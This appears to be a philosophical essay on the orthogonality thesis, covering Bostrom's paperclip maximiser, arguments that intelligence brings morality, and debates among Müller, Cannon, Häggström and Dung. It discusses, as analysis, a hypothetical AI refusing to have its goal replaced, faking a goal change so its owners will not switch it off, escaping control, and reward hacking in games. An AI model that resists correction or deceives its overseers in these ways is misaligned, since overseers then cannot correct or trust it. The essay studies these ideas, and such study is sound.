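Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, applied the idea to machines. His orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means instrumental intelligence.

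Bostrom's most famous example is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces it to a paper he wrote in 2003. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser would turn all the matter it could reach into paperclips, including people. It wouldn't need to hate anyone, since people would just be a source of atoms. Bostrom also imagines machines that count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculate the digits of pi forever.

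Many people find it hard to believe that a brilliant mind could have such a stupid goal, and Bostrom thinks this is because they are generalising from the few minds they know. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical, and their minds would be very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Bostrom borrows another example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, about old science fiction magazine covers that showed a giant insect-like alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and presumably never considered whether the alien would too. Someone who assumes that a superintelligent machine would find paperclips boring may also be projecting a human reaction onto a different kind of mind.

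Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume being right. He replies that even if some moral beliefs motivate people without an accompanying desire, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or might be highly intelligent without ever forming them. It might even be so alien that it had nothing like beliefs and desires.

Bostrom also considers Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom doesn't take a side, because the man could still be excellent at planning, for example at scheduling all his dental appointments for Tuesdays.

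If "intelligence" included having sensible goals, the thesis would be false by definition. But *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the AI reference site Arbital, points out that this definition wouldn't make a paperclip maximiser any less powerful.

### Two agents and three plans

A small example shows how one way of planning can serve opposite goals. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a feeder, which wants to feed as many people as possible, have to choose from three plans:

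| Plan | Paperclips made | People fed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 5 |

Both agents use the same procedure. They predict what each plan will produce, score the results by their own goal and carry out the plan with the highest score. They could share one computer for all their predictions, because only the scoring depends on the goal. The paperclip maximiser scores the plans 9, 2 and 5, and picks A. The feeder scores them 0, 8 and 5, and picks B.

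Now suppose both agents had started with bad information and believed that plan C would make 10 paperclips and feed 9 people. Both would have picked C, which would actually have made 5 paperclips and fed 5 people. Once they learn the true figures, the maximiser switches to A and gains 4 paperclips, while the feeder switches to B and feeds 3 more people. Better information improves both choices without changing either goal. It also leads the maximiser to feed nobody, when it would have fed 5 people under plan C.

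Suppose someone then offers to replace the maximiser's goal with the feeder's. The maximiser judges this offer, like everything else, by how many paperclips will result. If it accepts, it will choose B and make 2 paperclips. If it refuses, it will choose A and make 9, so it refuses.

This is the goal-preservation argument. Bostrom argues that an agent with almost any final goal has a reason to prevent changes to that goal, because it will do more to achieve the goal if it still has it. The argument applies to good goals too. The feeder would refuse the opposite switch because it would leave 8 people unfed. In Arbital's example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die.

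The argument is also a response to the common objection that a superintelligent machine would realise its goal was silly. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung accepts Müller and Cannon's point that such a machine could probably reconsider its goal, but he doubts that it would have any motive to change it. For example, a machine with the goal of making paperclips could explain very well why they don't matter and still continue making them.

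People do change their final goals, however. Bostrom mentions someone who doesn't particularly like children now but decides to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake. Dung replies that people may be no different from machines in this respect, because their truly final goals are drives such as eating and breathing, which they don't revise. This seems doubtful, since hunger strikers have starved themselves to death for a cause. He also replies that machines may differ from people, because in many AI systems the goal comes from a process separate from the system's reasoning, which may not be true of people. This second reply is more convincing, but it only applies to machines with this structure.

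### When an agent would change its goal

The maximiser refused to switch because the switch would have cost it paperclips. In other circumstances, a switch could gain it some. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an agent will usually have a reason to change its goal if three conditions hold:

1. It expects to do better by its old goal if it makes the change.
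2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can see, at least partly, what its goal is.

Suppose the maximiser's owners will turn it off before it makes anything unless they can see that it cares about feeding people. If it keeps its goal, it will make 0 paperclips. If it becomes a feeder, it will make 2. If the owners will accept a mixed goal, it can make more, so it would come to care about people as the best way to get paperclips. For example, if it valued each person fed at 0.9 of a paperclip, plan A would score 9, plan B 9.2 and plan C 9.5, so it would choose C and make 5 paperclips.

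The maximiser would prefer to fake the change and carry out plan A. The owners know this, so they will look for evidence that is hard to fake. Miller and colleagues therefore expect agents of this kind to make their goals easier to inspect.

Miller and colleagues tell a story in which a paperclip maximiser adds its programmers' wishes to its goal, and later the flourishing of humanity, so that nobody will turn it off. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, its goals no longer lead it to do so. This possibility is encouraging, but it depends on the machine being weak enough for long enough to need people's trust. They think that an agent far more powerful than everyone else would have no such reason to change its goals, and that the orthogonality thesis would apply to it in full.

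At the other extreme, they imagine many equally advanced agents competing so fiercely that any agent that falls slightly behind will die. These agents might give up nearly everything they originally cared about and end up with almost the same goal, the one that best helps them survive by influencing each other. If so, not every goal could go with every level of intelligence in every environment. Miller and colleagues accept that each pair could still be possible in some environment.

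These changes also might not make an agent good. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one agent could see that the other couldn't bear to receive less than $80, it would probably give the other $80, so a shrewd bargainer has a reason to become that unreasonable. If both agents do so, neither gets anything.

### What the planning example assumes

In the example, each agent stores its goal separately from its knowledge. An engineer could replace "paperclips" with "people fed" without changing any of the agent's predictions. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), the most detailed defence of the thesis, notes that the thesis is trivially true of machines with this design. His earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*, describes the goal in such a machine as "packaged neatly and separately from the intelligence module". But Armstrong points out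 that neural networks and human beings aren't like this. Since today's leading AI systems are neural networks, the example is at best a simplified picture of them.

It also assumes that each agent has one precise goal. A person with vague or conflicting goals may not be able to tell whether a change would be a loss.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the assumption in classical decision theory that what an agent knows is independent of what it wants. It argues that evolved intelligence is full of values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. On this view, scenarios that assume an absolute separation between knowledge and values are highly unrealistic.

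This is a reasonable objection to the example as a description of animals. But values tied to intelligence don't have to be good. A wolf learns where deer drink because it needs to eat, and it uses that knowledge to kill them. Dung thinks that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, someone would have to show that an agent can't have or learn certain abilities without certain final goals. Even that would be reassuring only if those goals were good.

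### Whether such minds are possible

The phrase "orthogonality thesis" can refer to claims of very different strength:

- **Possible:** highly intelligent minds with terrible or pointless goals could exist.
- **No harder to build:** making such a mind would be no more difficult than making an equally intelligent good one.
- **Likely:** people who build highly intelligent machines will probably end up with such minds.

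Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy in practice.

Armstrong admits that even this claim, "taken literally, is false". An agent that wanted to be much less efficient wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and it's hard to see how it would have become intelligent. He also excludes goals that are too complicated to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to check. Bostrom makes a similar exception for very simple minds, which may lack the memory for a complicated goal. None of these exceptions rules out a superintelligent paperclip maximiser.

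Armstrong defends what remains by arguing that anyone who denies it would have to believe there is some goal that no capable agent could pursue. They would also have to believe that a human society that badly wanted to build an agent with that goal would fail, even with a million years and enormous resources. And they would have to believe that the society couldn't pursue the goal effectively itself, however motivated it was.

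Arbital makes the same point with the example of rich aliens who offer people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips. They would open mines, build factories and do whatever research helped. If a desire for money can direct people's intelligence towards making paperclips, it is hard to see why a desire for paperclips couldn't.

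This is a strong argument. The success of the people in the example shows that a highly intelligent agent can work towards paperclips, but not that an agent could have become so intelligent if it had only ever wanted paperclips. These people grew up wanting food, friends and approval, and they learned to think while pursuing those things.

Armstrong's argument about "oracles" partly fills the gap. He uses the word for a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone carried out a given plan. Suppose an engineer connects an oracle to a machine of ordinary human ability that wants paperclips. The second machine asks the oracle about each plan and picks the one that would make the most paperclips. Together they amount to a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, whatever goals the oracle needed to become so intelligent. Someone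 who thinks this can't happen has to argue that nobody could build an oracle or that it would refuse to help.

Armstrong also repeats an online commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. The question is funny, but it is a weaker argument because people who expect intelligence to bring goodness usually mean general intelligence, not skill at chess.

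### Whether they would be as easy to build

Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved his thesis for machines that people could build. Arbital's strong form of the thesis is the bolder claim that a mind that pursues paperclips needn't be twisted or defective, and that its only difficulty is working out how to make them. Bostrom goes further still, and thinks it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi than one with human-like values.

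Bostrom's view makes sense if programmers have to write the goal by hand, since they can define a digit of pi exactly but nobody can define a good life that precisely. It is less obviously true if the machine learns from examples of human speech and behaviour. Such a machine may learn a great deal about what people value, though this knowledge might not shape its goals.

Dung finds some evidence in reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour to get more of a numerical reward. Dung argues that designers can train a system to become excellent at earning the reward, more or less whatever they choose to reward. Some systems have learned to collect points in a video game without playing it as intended, for example by moving in circles indefinitely, and their skill didn't lead them to do anything more sensible.

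Dung sets several limits on this argument. The reward can't be too rare, or the system will have little to learn from. Nobody knows yet whether designers could use just any reward to train a system to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems. If they couldn't, broad intelligence would somewhat limit an agent's goals. Dung is also unsure how far the argument extends to systems trained in other ways, and cites a claim that systems trained only on labelled examples can't have goals at all.

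A system trained on a reward also may not have that reward as its final goal. A girl whose parents pay her to practise the piano may end up loving money, music or her parents' approval. If machines are like her, designers can train great skill with almost any reward and still not know what goal they have produced. That would make it harder to build a paperclip maximiser on purpose, and just as hard to be sure of building a good machine.

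### Whether they are likely

The claim that such minds are possible doesn't establish that AI is dangerous. A skilled baker could still put arsenic in the bread, so skill alone isn't a good reason to trust a loaf. But that possibility doesn't show how many loaves are poisoned. To find that out, people would need to know what bakers want, how often they make mistakes and whether anyone checks the bread.

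Suppose AI developers accidentally give one powerful machine in ten a harmful goal, and catch nine out of ten of these mistakes. Then one machine in a hundred gets through with a harmful goal. If they instead make the mistake half the time and catch half of the mistakes, one machine in four gets through. The possibility claim is equally true in both of these invented cases, so it can't help anyone decide which is closer to reality.

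Counting possible goals shows which kinds are likely only if developers pick goals at random. In that case, a superintelligent machine would almost certainly have a goal that leaves no room for human beings, because most of the goals a mind could have are like that. Armstrong expects developers to aim at a narrow target instead, though he warns that they may give a machine exactly the goal they intended and realise later that it wasn't what they wanted.

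According to Arbital, the possibility claim means that people can build a nice AI, but also that if they fail, the machine won't automatically decide to be nice. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that if agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power, then before releasing a highly intelligent agent, people shouldn't be extremely confident that it won't do the same. Dung thinks the risk of an existential catastrophe is significant if superintelligence is likely to exist and giving it harmless goals is very difficult. He calls both of these strong assumptions, and the orthogonality thesis supports neither.

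## Arguments that a more intelligent agent would be a better one

Many philosophers have thought that intelligence leads an agent towards good goals. If they are right, a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is impossible or very unlikely. Some appeal to knowledge or reason, and others to the existence of moral truths or the way minds learn.

### Virtue as knowledge

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates rejects the popular opinion that people often know what is best and do something else because pleasure or fear overcomes them. He argues roughly as follows:

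1. Everyone wants what is best for themselves.
2. So nobody who knows that one option is better than another will choose the worse one.
3. So people who choose badly don't know what is best, and someone who knew would always choose well.

The usual reply is that people suffer from weakness of will. A man who has sworn to stop drinking may know, as he pours his third glass, that he is making a mistake. Aristotle objected that Socrates' view plainly conflicts with such cases. Socrates would answer that the drinker doesn't really know. Pleasures look bigger when they are close, just as objects do, so the glass in front of him seems to outweigh tomorrow's headache, and he needs an art of measurement that corrects for distance. This describes some drinkers well, but others would say the drink was a mistake if asked at that moment, and would drink it anyway.

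A machine might not have weakness of will, since engineers needn't give it appetites that its judgement can't control. But a machine with perfect self-control could still be dangerous, because Socrates' argument implies only that the agent will pursue its own good. A paperclip maximiser with a perfect art of measurement would never sacrifice two paperclips next year for one today. To show that it would treat others well, Socrates would also need his claim from other dialogues that injustice always harms the person who commits it. That may be true of human beings, who need friends and have to live with their consciences, but it is hard to see how it would apply to a machine with no conscience and no need for friends.

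### Reason as the source of morality

Under Kant's categorical imperative, people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. In one of his examples, a man borrows money and promises to repay it, though he knows he can't. If everyone in difficulty did this, nobody would believe such promises, and he couldn't borrow anything. So he can't act on his principle and also will that everyone follow it.

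Kant thought that this command comes from reason and applies to every rational being, which would include a rational machine. As Müller and Cannon read him, more rational or intelligent agents see more clearly what is moral and are more motivated to do it. That reading fits Kant's remarks about the cold-blooded villain only if rationality means more than cleverness.

However, the borrower can easily avoid contradiction, because he doesn't want everyone to follow his principle. He wants other people to keep their promises, so that lenders go on trusting borrowers, while he breaks his own. He is inconsistent only if he also accepts that whatever is permissible for him is permissible for anyone in his position. An agent that cares only about paperclips may never have thought of its actions as permissible or impermissible.

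Gewirth tried to close this gap. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he argued that any agent commits itself to respecting others simply by acting:

1. An agent that acts for a purpose regards that purpose as good.
2. It can't achieve its purposes without freedom and well-being, so it must regard these as necessary goods.
3. It must therefore claim a right to them, meaning that others ought not to take them away.
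4. It can base this claim only on being an agent with purposes.
5. Other agents have purposes too, so it must grant them the same right or contradict itself.

Alan Gewirth called his rule the principle of generic consistency. If his argument for it works, a machine that violates people's rights is making a logical mistake.

The step from needing something to claiming a right to it is doubtful. A burglar needs the householder to stay asleep, but he can walk quietly without believing that the householder has a duty to sleep. A machine could likewise need electricity and try to secure it without believing that anyone ought to supply it.

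Gewirth could reply that the machine must at least think that, from its point of view, others ought not to switch it off. Consistency then requires it to accept that, from people's point of view, it ought not to kill them. But it can accept this and still kill them, just as a chess player can accept that, from her opponent's point of view, she ought to lose, and still try to win. Consistency would require the machine to respect people's interests only if it already gave their point of view some weight in its decisions.

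### Moral truths that motivate whoever knows them

Another argument starts from the existence of moral truths. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, identifies the three premises it needs:

1. Some moral claims are objectively true (moral realism).
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn which ones are true. He calls this moral cognitivism, though philosophers more often use that term for the view that moral judgements are beliefs.
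3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the moral truth will act on it (a strong form of moral internalism).
4. So any sufficiently intelligent agent will act morally.

He calls the three premises together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers disagree about all of them, and he is sceptical himself. But he concedes that if they are true, they defeat most of his own case for expecting a superintelligent paperclip maximiser to keep its goal.

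A moral realist will probably find it easy to believe that a superintelligence could learn moral truths. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares these truths to theorems. If a human, a machine and an extraterrestrial all prove the same theorem correctly, they will agree about it. If moral truths are like that, she thinks there is "a decent chance" that people and machines would come to share moral values. She isn't certain, because how anyone discovers such truths is still an open question.

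A defender of the argument could add that imagining a brilliant paperclip maximiser proves little. People can also imagine a brilliant biologist who rejects evolution, but they would still expect a superintelligence to accept evolution.

But accepting evolution doesn't require anyone to do anything. Sekatskaya points out that recognising an obligation doesn't force an agent to meet it, since agents can break moral laws but not physical ones. The argument therefore depends heavily on internalism.

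Dung considers a strong version of internalism, on which anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. The standard objection is that an amoralist could understand morality very well and not care about it. For example, a professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers on duties to the poor and give her students wise advice, but feel no inclination to act on any of it. Strong internalists usually accept that she could exist but deny that she sincerely judges that she ought to help the poor. On one explanation, which Dung credits to the philosopher R. M. Hare, she uses "ought" only in an "inverted commas" sense, roughly to report what other people consider obligatory. An atheist can similarly tell a guest which foods a religion forbids without feeling bound by the rule.

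On Dung's account, internalism limits what counts as a sincere moral judgement but doesn't predict what an intelligent agent will do. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, a strong internalist would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting".

His point makes it hard to accept the premises together. If knowing a moral truth includes being motivated by it, intelligence may not be enough to know moral truths. If it doesn't, a machine could know all of them and not care. The argument works only if, in the same sense of "know", intelligence guarantees knowing moral truths and knowing them guarantees being motivated by them.

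Müller and Cannon object that people who worry about AI can't simply assume that a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation. They ask whether such a machine is possible, and whether a superintelligence with no motivation at all would be a threat. The first question is fair, but the second doesn't apply to Dung's example, in which the machine is motivated to make paperclips.

### Whether moral reasons move any rational agent

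Dung's reply works against internalists who tie motivation to sincere judgement, but other philosophers tie it to rationality, holding that moral reasons move any fully rational agent. On their view, a machine that knew how much people were suffering and didn't care would be making a mistake, much like someone who accepts that all humans are mortal but makes an exception for himself. Their claim doesn't depend on whether the machine's judgements count as sincere, because it is about how reason affects an agent, not what "judgement" means.

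Dung mentions a related view, on which moral judgements motivate people who are practically rational, but he answers that a superintelligence might not be practically rational. Whether it would be depends on what "rational" means. In a thin sense, an agent is rational if it weighs evidence well, avoids contradictions and finds effective means to its goals, and a paperclip maximiser can do all of that. In a thicker sense, a rational agent also cares about whatever there is reason to care about. The maximiser may well be irrational in this sense, and reasoning superbly in the thin sense does not guarantee that a machine will be rational in the thick one.

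A defender can respond that excellent reasoning brings insight into what matters, just as it brings insight into mathematics. But a mathematician who starts from a false assumption may discover the mistake by deriving a contradiction. A machine that values only paperclips can plan for a thousand years without reaching one, so it would need some other way to find out that it was wrong. The defender has to show that agents can't become excellent at science and planning without being moved by moral reasons, and no definition of rationality can show that.

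Even a superintelligence that always did what was objectively right might not be safe for people. Häggström cites Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and suffering. The machine would then have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are a very inefficient source of pleasure by that standard, so it would kill everyone. Bostrom suggested that if people could still choose the machine's values, they might let it convert nearly the whole accessible universe but keep the Milky Way for themselves. Müller and Cannon accept that human extinction might be ethically best, but doubt that anyone should then call it a risk.

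Häggström concludes that the Tall Order lowers the risk without removing it. With invented numbers, someone might put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true. If they give it a 30% chance of being true, the overall risk is 0.7 × 10%, or 7%. The possibility of hedonium is a reason to put the risk above zero even if the Tall Order is true.

### Whether minds learn morality along with everything else

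Perhaps agents can't become excellent at science and planning without also becoming responsive to moral reasons. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, examines how an agent could come to notice the ethically relevant features of a situation and respond well to them. Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, describes how he uses neuroscience and psychology to explain how people and other animals acquire moral abilities as they grow up, and then asks whether machines could develop in a similar way. His view suggests this argument:

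1. Learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant facts depend on each other.
2. A superintelligence will be extremely good at responding to evidence.
3. So it will probably be good at responding to ethically relevant facts too.

A toddler who grabs a toy and sees another child cry learns about other minds and about harm at the same time, and she might not learn either lesson as well without the other. Railton, quoted by Dung, suggests that ethical responsiveness could be a deep feature of generally intelligent machines, "not easily removed without serious impairment of other aspects of general intelligence". He doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral, so he could accept the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible. But if he is right, developers who aim only for intelligence will tend to get moral abilities as well.

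Dung replies that an agent can have moral ability without moral motivation. A confidence trickster, for example, is very good at noticing that a widow is lonely, and uses this to rob her.

This is a good reply if the argument is only about competence. But Railton's idea of ethical sensitivity includes responding appropriately, and the trickster doesn't. If appropriate responses develop together with general intelligence, some motivation presumably comes with them. The trickster shows that an adult can read people well without caring about them, but not that he could have learned to do so if he had never cared about anyone, even as a child. Studies of psychopathy are relevant to that question for humans, but they may reveal less about machines, which can study millions of descriptions of lonely people without ever having needed a friend.

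*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes a similar case for language models. They learn by predicting human text, and people mostly write things that their readers will find morally acceptable. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly choose something like "morally wrong", because most people would. The paper concludes that these models absorb values along with knowledge, so the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them.

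The paper also argues that a machine with only one goal couldn't be very intelligent, because it would have too many possibilities to check. Even a 500-word answer, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, allows 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ different sequences, more than any computer could compare. Human beings and language models avoid this problem by considering only the options that seem relevant, which, according to the paper, they pick out using their many values.

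But a machine doesn't have to compare every possibility to be dangerous. Chess programs find superb moves without examining every possible game, and a paperclip maximiser would need only good plans, not the best one. The paper answers that shortcuts that work in the wider world incorporate human values. If someone asks a language model to design an extremely productive paperclip factory, it won't propose human flesh as a raw material, since nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. The paper allows a possible exception for models trained on commentaries on Bostrom's thought experiment.

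That exception is larger than it seems, because people have also written many murder mysteries, war plans and accounts of fraud, and a model that can continue them has learned how wicked plans work. Dung also notes that after training commercial language models to predict text, developers train them by reinforcement learning, so a finished model's behavior depends on what the developers rewarded as well as on what people have written.

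Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, offer a mathematical reason to expect moral reasoning to improve with computing power. They treat moral reasoning as a calculation whose breadth is how many people and relationships it takes into account, and whose depth is how far ahead it follows the consequences. In their simplest model, a calculation with breadth b and depth H requires αb + βbHᵖ units of computation, where α, β and p are constants. If p is 1 and the amount of computation available is large but fixed, an agent that doubles the breadth has to roughly halve the depth. An agent with more computing power can increase both.

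They illustrate this with an online network of two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects the groups. A moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. Scores closer to zero are better, and mean less extreme opinions and less disagreement:

| Steps the moderator looks ahead | Sanction the extremists only | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
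| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

When a moderator sanctions the connector, extreme opinions soon stop spreading, but the sanction also causes resentment that slowly spreads through all of the connector's relationships. A moderator who looks ten steps ahead foresees this and makes the right choice, but one who looks only two steps ahead does not.

The example shows how more computation can help an agent that already has a good goal. Kanwal and colleagues say that they measure progress against a fixed moral objective. A moderator who wanted the network as divided as possible, and had to choose one of these two sanctions, would benefit just as much from greater moral depth, which would make him better at doing harm. He would sanction only the extremists if he looked two steps ahead, but looking ten steps ahead would show him that sanctioning the connector too would divide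 the network more.

If training did lead a machine to care about people, greater intelligence might help it keep caring, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill. Sekatskaya thinks a superintelligence that could rewrite itself might choose to keep its moral sense, provided it was a free agent and wholeheartedly identified with its moral values. But this is no reason to expect the machine to have good values in the first place.

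### Whether the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses

Müller and Cannon don't try to prove that a superintelligence would be good. They argue that the usual case for thinking it dangerous is invalid. They set out that case as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

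They think both premises are true but use "intelligence" in different senses. The machine that escapes control has general intelligence, like a person's but greater, while the intelligence that can go with any goal is instrumental. An argument that changes the meaning of a word halfway through is invalid even if its premises are true. For example, feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, but it doesn't follow that there are no dark feathers.

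Their table shows how each kind of intelligence fits with each claim:

| | Orthogonality | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental intelligence | Consistent | Inconsistent? |
| General intelligence | Inconsistent? | Consistent |

A program with purely instrumental intelligence can play Go better than any human and still be harmless, because it never considers anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could think of these things couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

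Müller and Cannon support this with the fact that people revise their goals. An adult playing chess with a young child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win. People also imagine moral progress for themselves and their societies. Someone who defends orthogonality could claim that a superintelligence couldn't reflect on its goals, wouldn't do so, would never revise them, or would revise them without acting on the change. Müller and Cannon think human experience counts against all four claims.

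Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because a machine good enough at achieving its goals in the real world will be able to escape control. Dung finds it plausible that an AI could overpower humanity even if it surpassed people only in some strategically important areas.

Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals. He thinks that how often it would do so is an open question and may depend on its design. But he accepts the goal-preservation argument, so he expects it to change its goals only in special situations, such as when a more powerful machine threatens it.

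He also answers the question about Go. A machine can consider a claim without believing it, and greater intelligence should make it less likely to believe false ones. Take the claim that killing all humans would be bad, other things being equal. If "bad" means bad for winning at Go, the claim is false, and an intelligent Go player will reject it. If "bad" means contrary to the Ten Commandments, the machine can accept the claim without changing what it does, because it doesn't care about the Ten Commandments.

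One of Müller and Cannon's own examples supports him. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who carries out orders, and general intelligence to an army general who keeps redefining the problem as the battle changes. The general may even decide to lose a battle to win the war, but in their example she never asks whether the war is worth winning. An agent can evidently take a very wide view of its situation and still serve one fixed goal.

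Häggström's position has a weakness too, which he partly admits. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal, and switch to it. Häggström answered that if it did switch, its goal had always been to maximise paperclips until it found something worthier, not simply to maximise them. He concedes that this is a little circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which the Tall Order would call into question. His answer also makes his view hard to test, since anyone could redescribe any change of goal in the same way, and it doesn't help engineers find out which of the two goals their machine has.

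### What each side still has to show

Häggström takes up Stuart Armstrong's suggestion that a machine's goal might move through a space of possible goals as the machine revises it. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the goal can settle almost anywhere in that space. If the Tall Order is right, it always settles in the same place. There might also be a moderate number of places where it can settle, some good for people and some terrible, and then a great deal would depend on which goal developers gave the machine at the start.

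People who expect intelligence to bring goodness have to show that greater intelligence leads agents to better goals. Müller and Cannon have good evidence that intelligent agents can revise their goals, but people revise theirs for the worse as well as for the better. A gentle student, for example, can spend years thinking about injustice and end up planting bombs. The improvement also has to come before the agent does irreversible harm. A machine might kill everyone to make paperclips and realise only a century later that paperclips don't matter.

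People who expect a machine's goals to stay fixed have to show that this is true of the machines developers actually build. The goal-preservation argument applies to an agent that already has a definite goal and judges everything by it. A language model that has absorbed thousands of conflicting human purposes may have no such goal, and in that case reflection could change it a great deal, for better or worse. To show that the danger is serious, proponents of the argument would also need evidence that developers are likely to start a machine with values close to bad ones that it would then settle into.

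## Whether the power to destroy is a sign of wisdom

If a machine defeated humanity, some people would take its victory as proof that it was the wiser party. That belief runs together three claims:

1. Intelligence gives an agent power.
2. That power includes the power to destroy.
3. Having or using the power to destroy shows wisdom.

The third claim doesn't follow from the other two, and it is plainly false if it covers every kind of destroyer. The rats and pigs that sailors brought to Mauritius helped wipe out the dodo, and nobody thinks this made them wiser than the dodo. Someone could reply that destructive power is a sign of wisdom only when it comes from great intelligence. Nuclear weapons are the standard test of that narrower claim, because building them took great intelligence.

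### Nuclear weapons

Omar Bradley, the US Army's Chief of Staff, gave his *Armistice Day Address* (1948) to the Boston Chamber of Commerce on 10 November. He described "a world of nuclear giants and ethical infants" that had achieved "brilliance without wisdom, power without conscience". A writer in The Spectator (1948) remarked that people had said similar things before, perhaps often, but not always with the same authority.

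Bradley wanted the United States to stay militarily strong enough that no aggressor could miscalculate. But he thought that modern war destroys the winner as well as the loser, so the way to win an atomic war is to make sure it never starts.

His speech is an opinion and doesn't measure anyone's wisdom, but its date raises a problem for the third claim. In 1948 only the United States had atomic bombs. If the power to destroy showed wisdom, the United States would have been by far the wisest country in the world, and the Soviet Union would have become much wiser on the day it tested its first bomb in August 1949.

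In *Knowledge and Wisdom*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell listed qualities that contribute to wisdom. The first was a sense of proportion, which means noticing everything that matters to a problem and giving each part its due weight. He added an awareness of the ends of human life, and feelings that reach beyond one's own time and place. A physicist can do brilliant work without any of these. In Russell's example, a physicist studies the atom out of pure curiosity and incidentally gives "powerful lunatics the means of destroying the human race". Since the lunatics get this power from the physicist's work, having it doesn't necessarily show that they are clever, let alone wise.

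Russell also imagines two men, Mr A and Mr B, who hate and destroy each other. If destroying someone proved that you were wiser than they were, each man would be wiser than the other, which is impossible. A nuclear war that killed everyone on both sides would produce the same contradiction.

He thought a person could be both powerful and wise. He admired Elizabeth I, Henry IV of France and Abraham Lincoln for being both wise and effective. But he admired them for how they used their power, and he warned that every increase in skill also increases people's capacity for evil if their purposes are unwise.

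In July 1955, Russell and Albert Einstein presented the public with a choice, in Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), between "continual progress in happiness, knowledge, and wisdom" and death "because we cannot forget our quarrels". The physicist Joseph Rotblat, quoted in Pugwash's *London launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), called the manifesto the last message from a man who symbolised the heights the human intellect can reach. It would be strange to conclude that the people who had bombs were wiser than Einstein, who had none and was pleading with them not to use theirs.

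No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This may show some wisdom, though fear and luck could also explain it. If it does show wisdom, the evidence is that governments held back, not that they could kill millions.

*Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them* (Xie, 2025) ends with a letter from a 1974 book for teachers by the psychologist Haim Ginott. The letter's writer, a concentration camp survivor, remembers gas chambers built by "learned engineers" and children poisoned by "educated physicians". These killers had training, organisation and almost unlimited power over their victims. Nobody should call them wiser than the children they murdered, and that is enough to refute the third claim.

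### Persson and Savulescu against Harris

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that making people more intelligent would be dangerous unless people also became morally better. Their critic John Harris sets out their main claims in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*. The first three are roughly:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
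2. Scientific progress makes it possible for ever smaller groups to harm millions of people, and cognitive enhancement (improving people's thinking, for example with drugs or implants) would speed that progress up.
3. In a population as large as the earth's, a few people will be wicked enough to want to do it, unless moral improvement is very widespread.

It is easy to believe that destroying something usually takes less skill than making it. In an hour, one person with a match can burn down a house that took ten builders a year to build. If the claim is true, the power to destroy is also weak evidence of intelligence.

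Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 100 million wants to commit mass murder on this scale, or 80 people in a population of 8 billion. If one person in a thousand has the ability, the expected number of people with both the wish and the ability is 0.08, so there probably won't be any. If enhancement gives the ability to one person in ten, there will be about eight.

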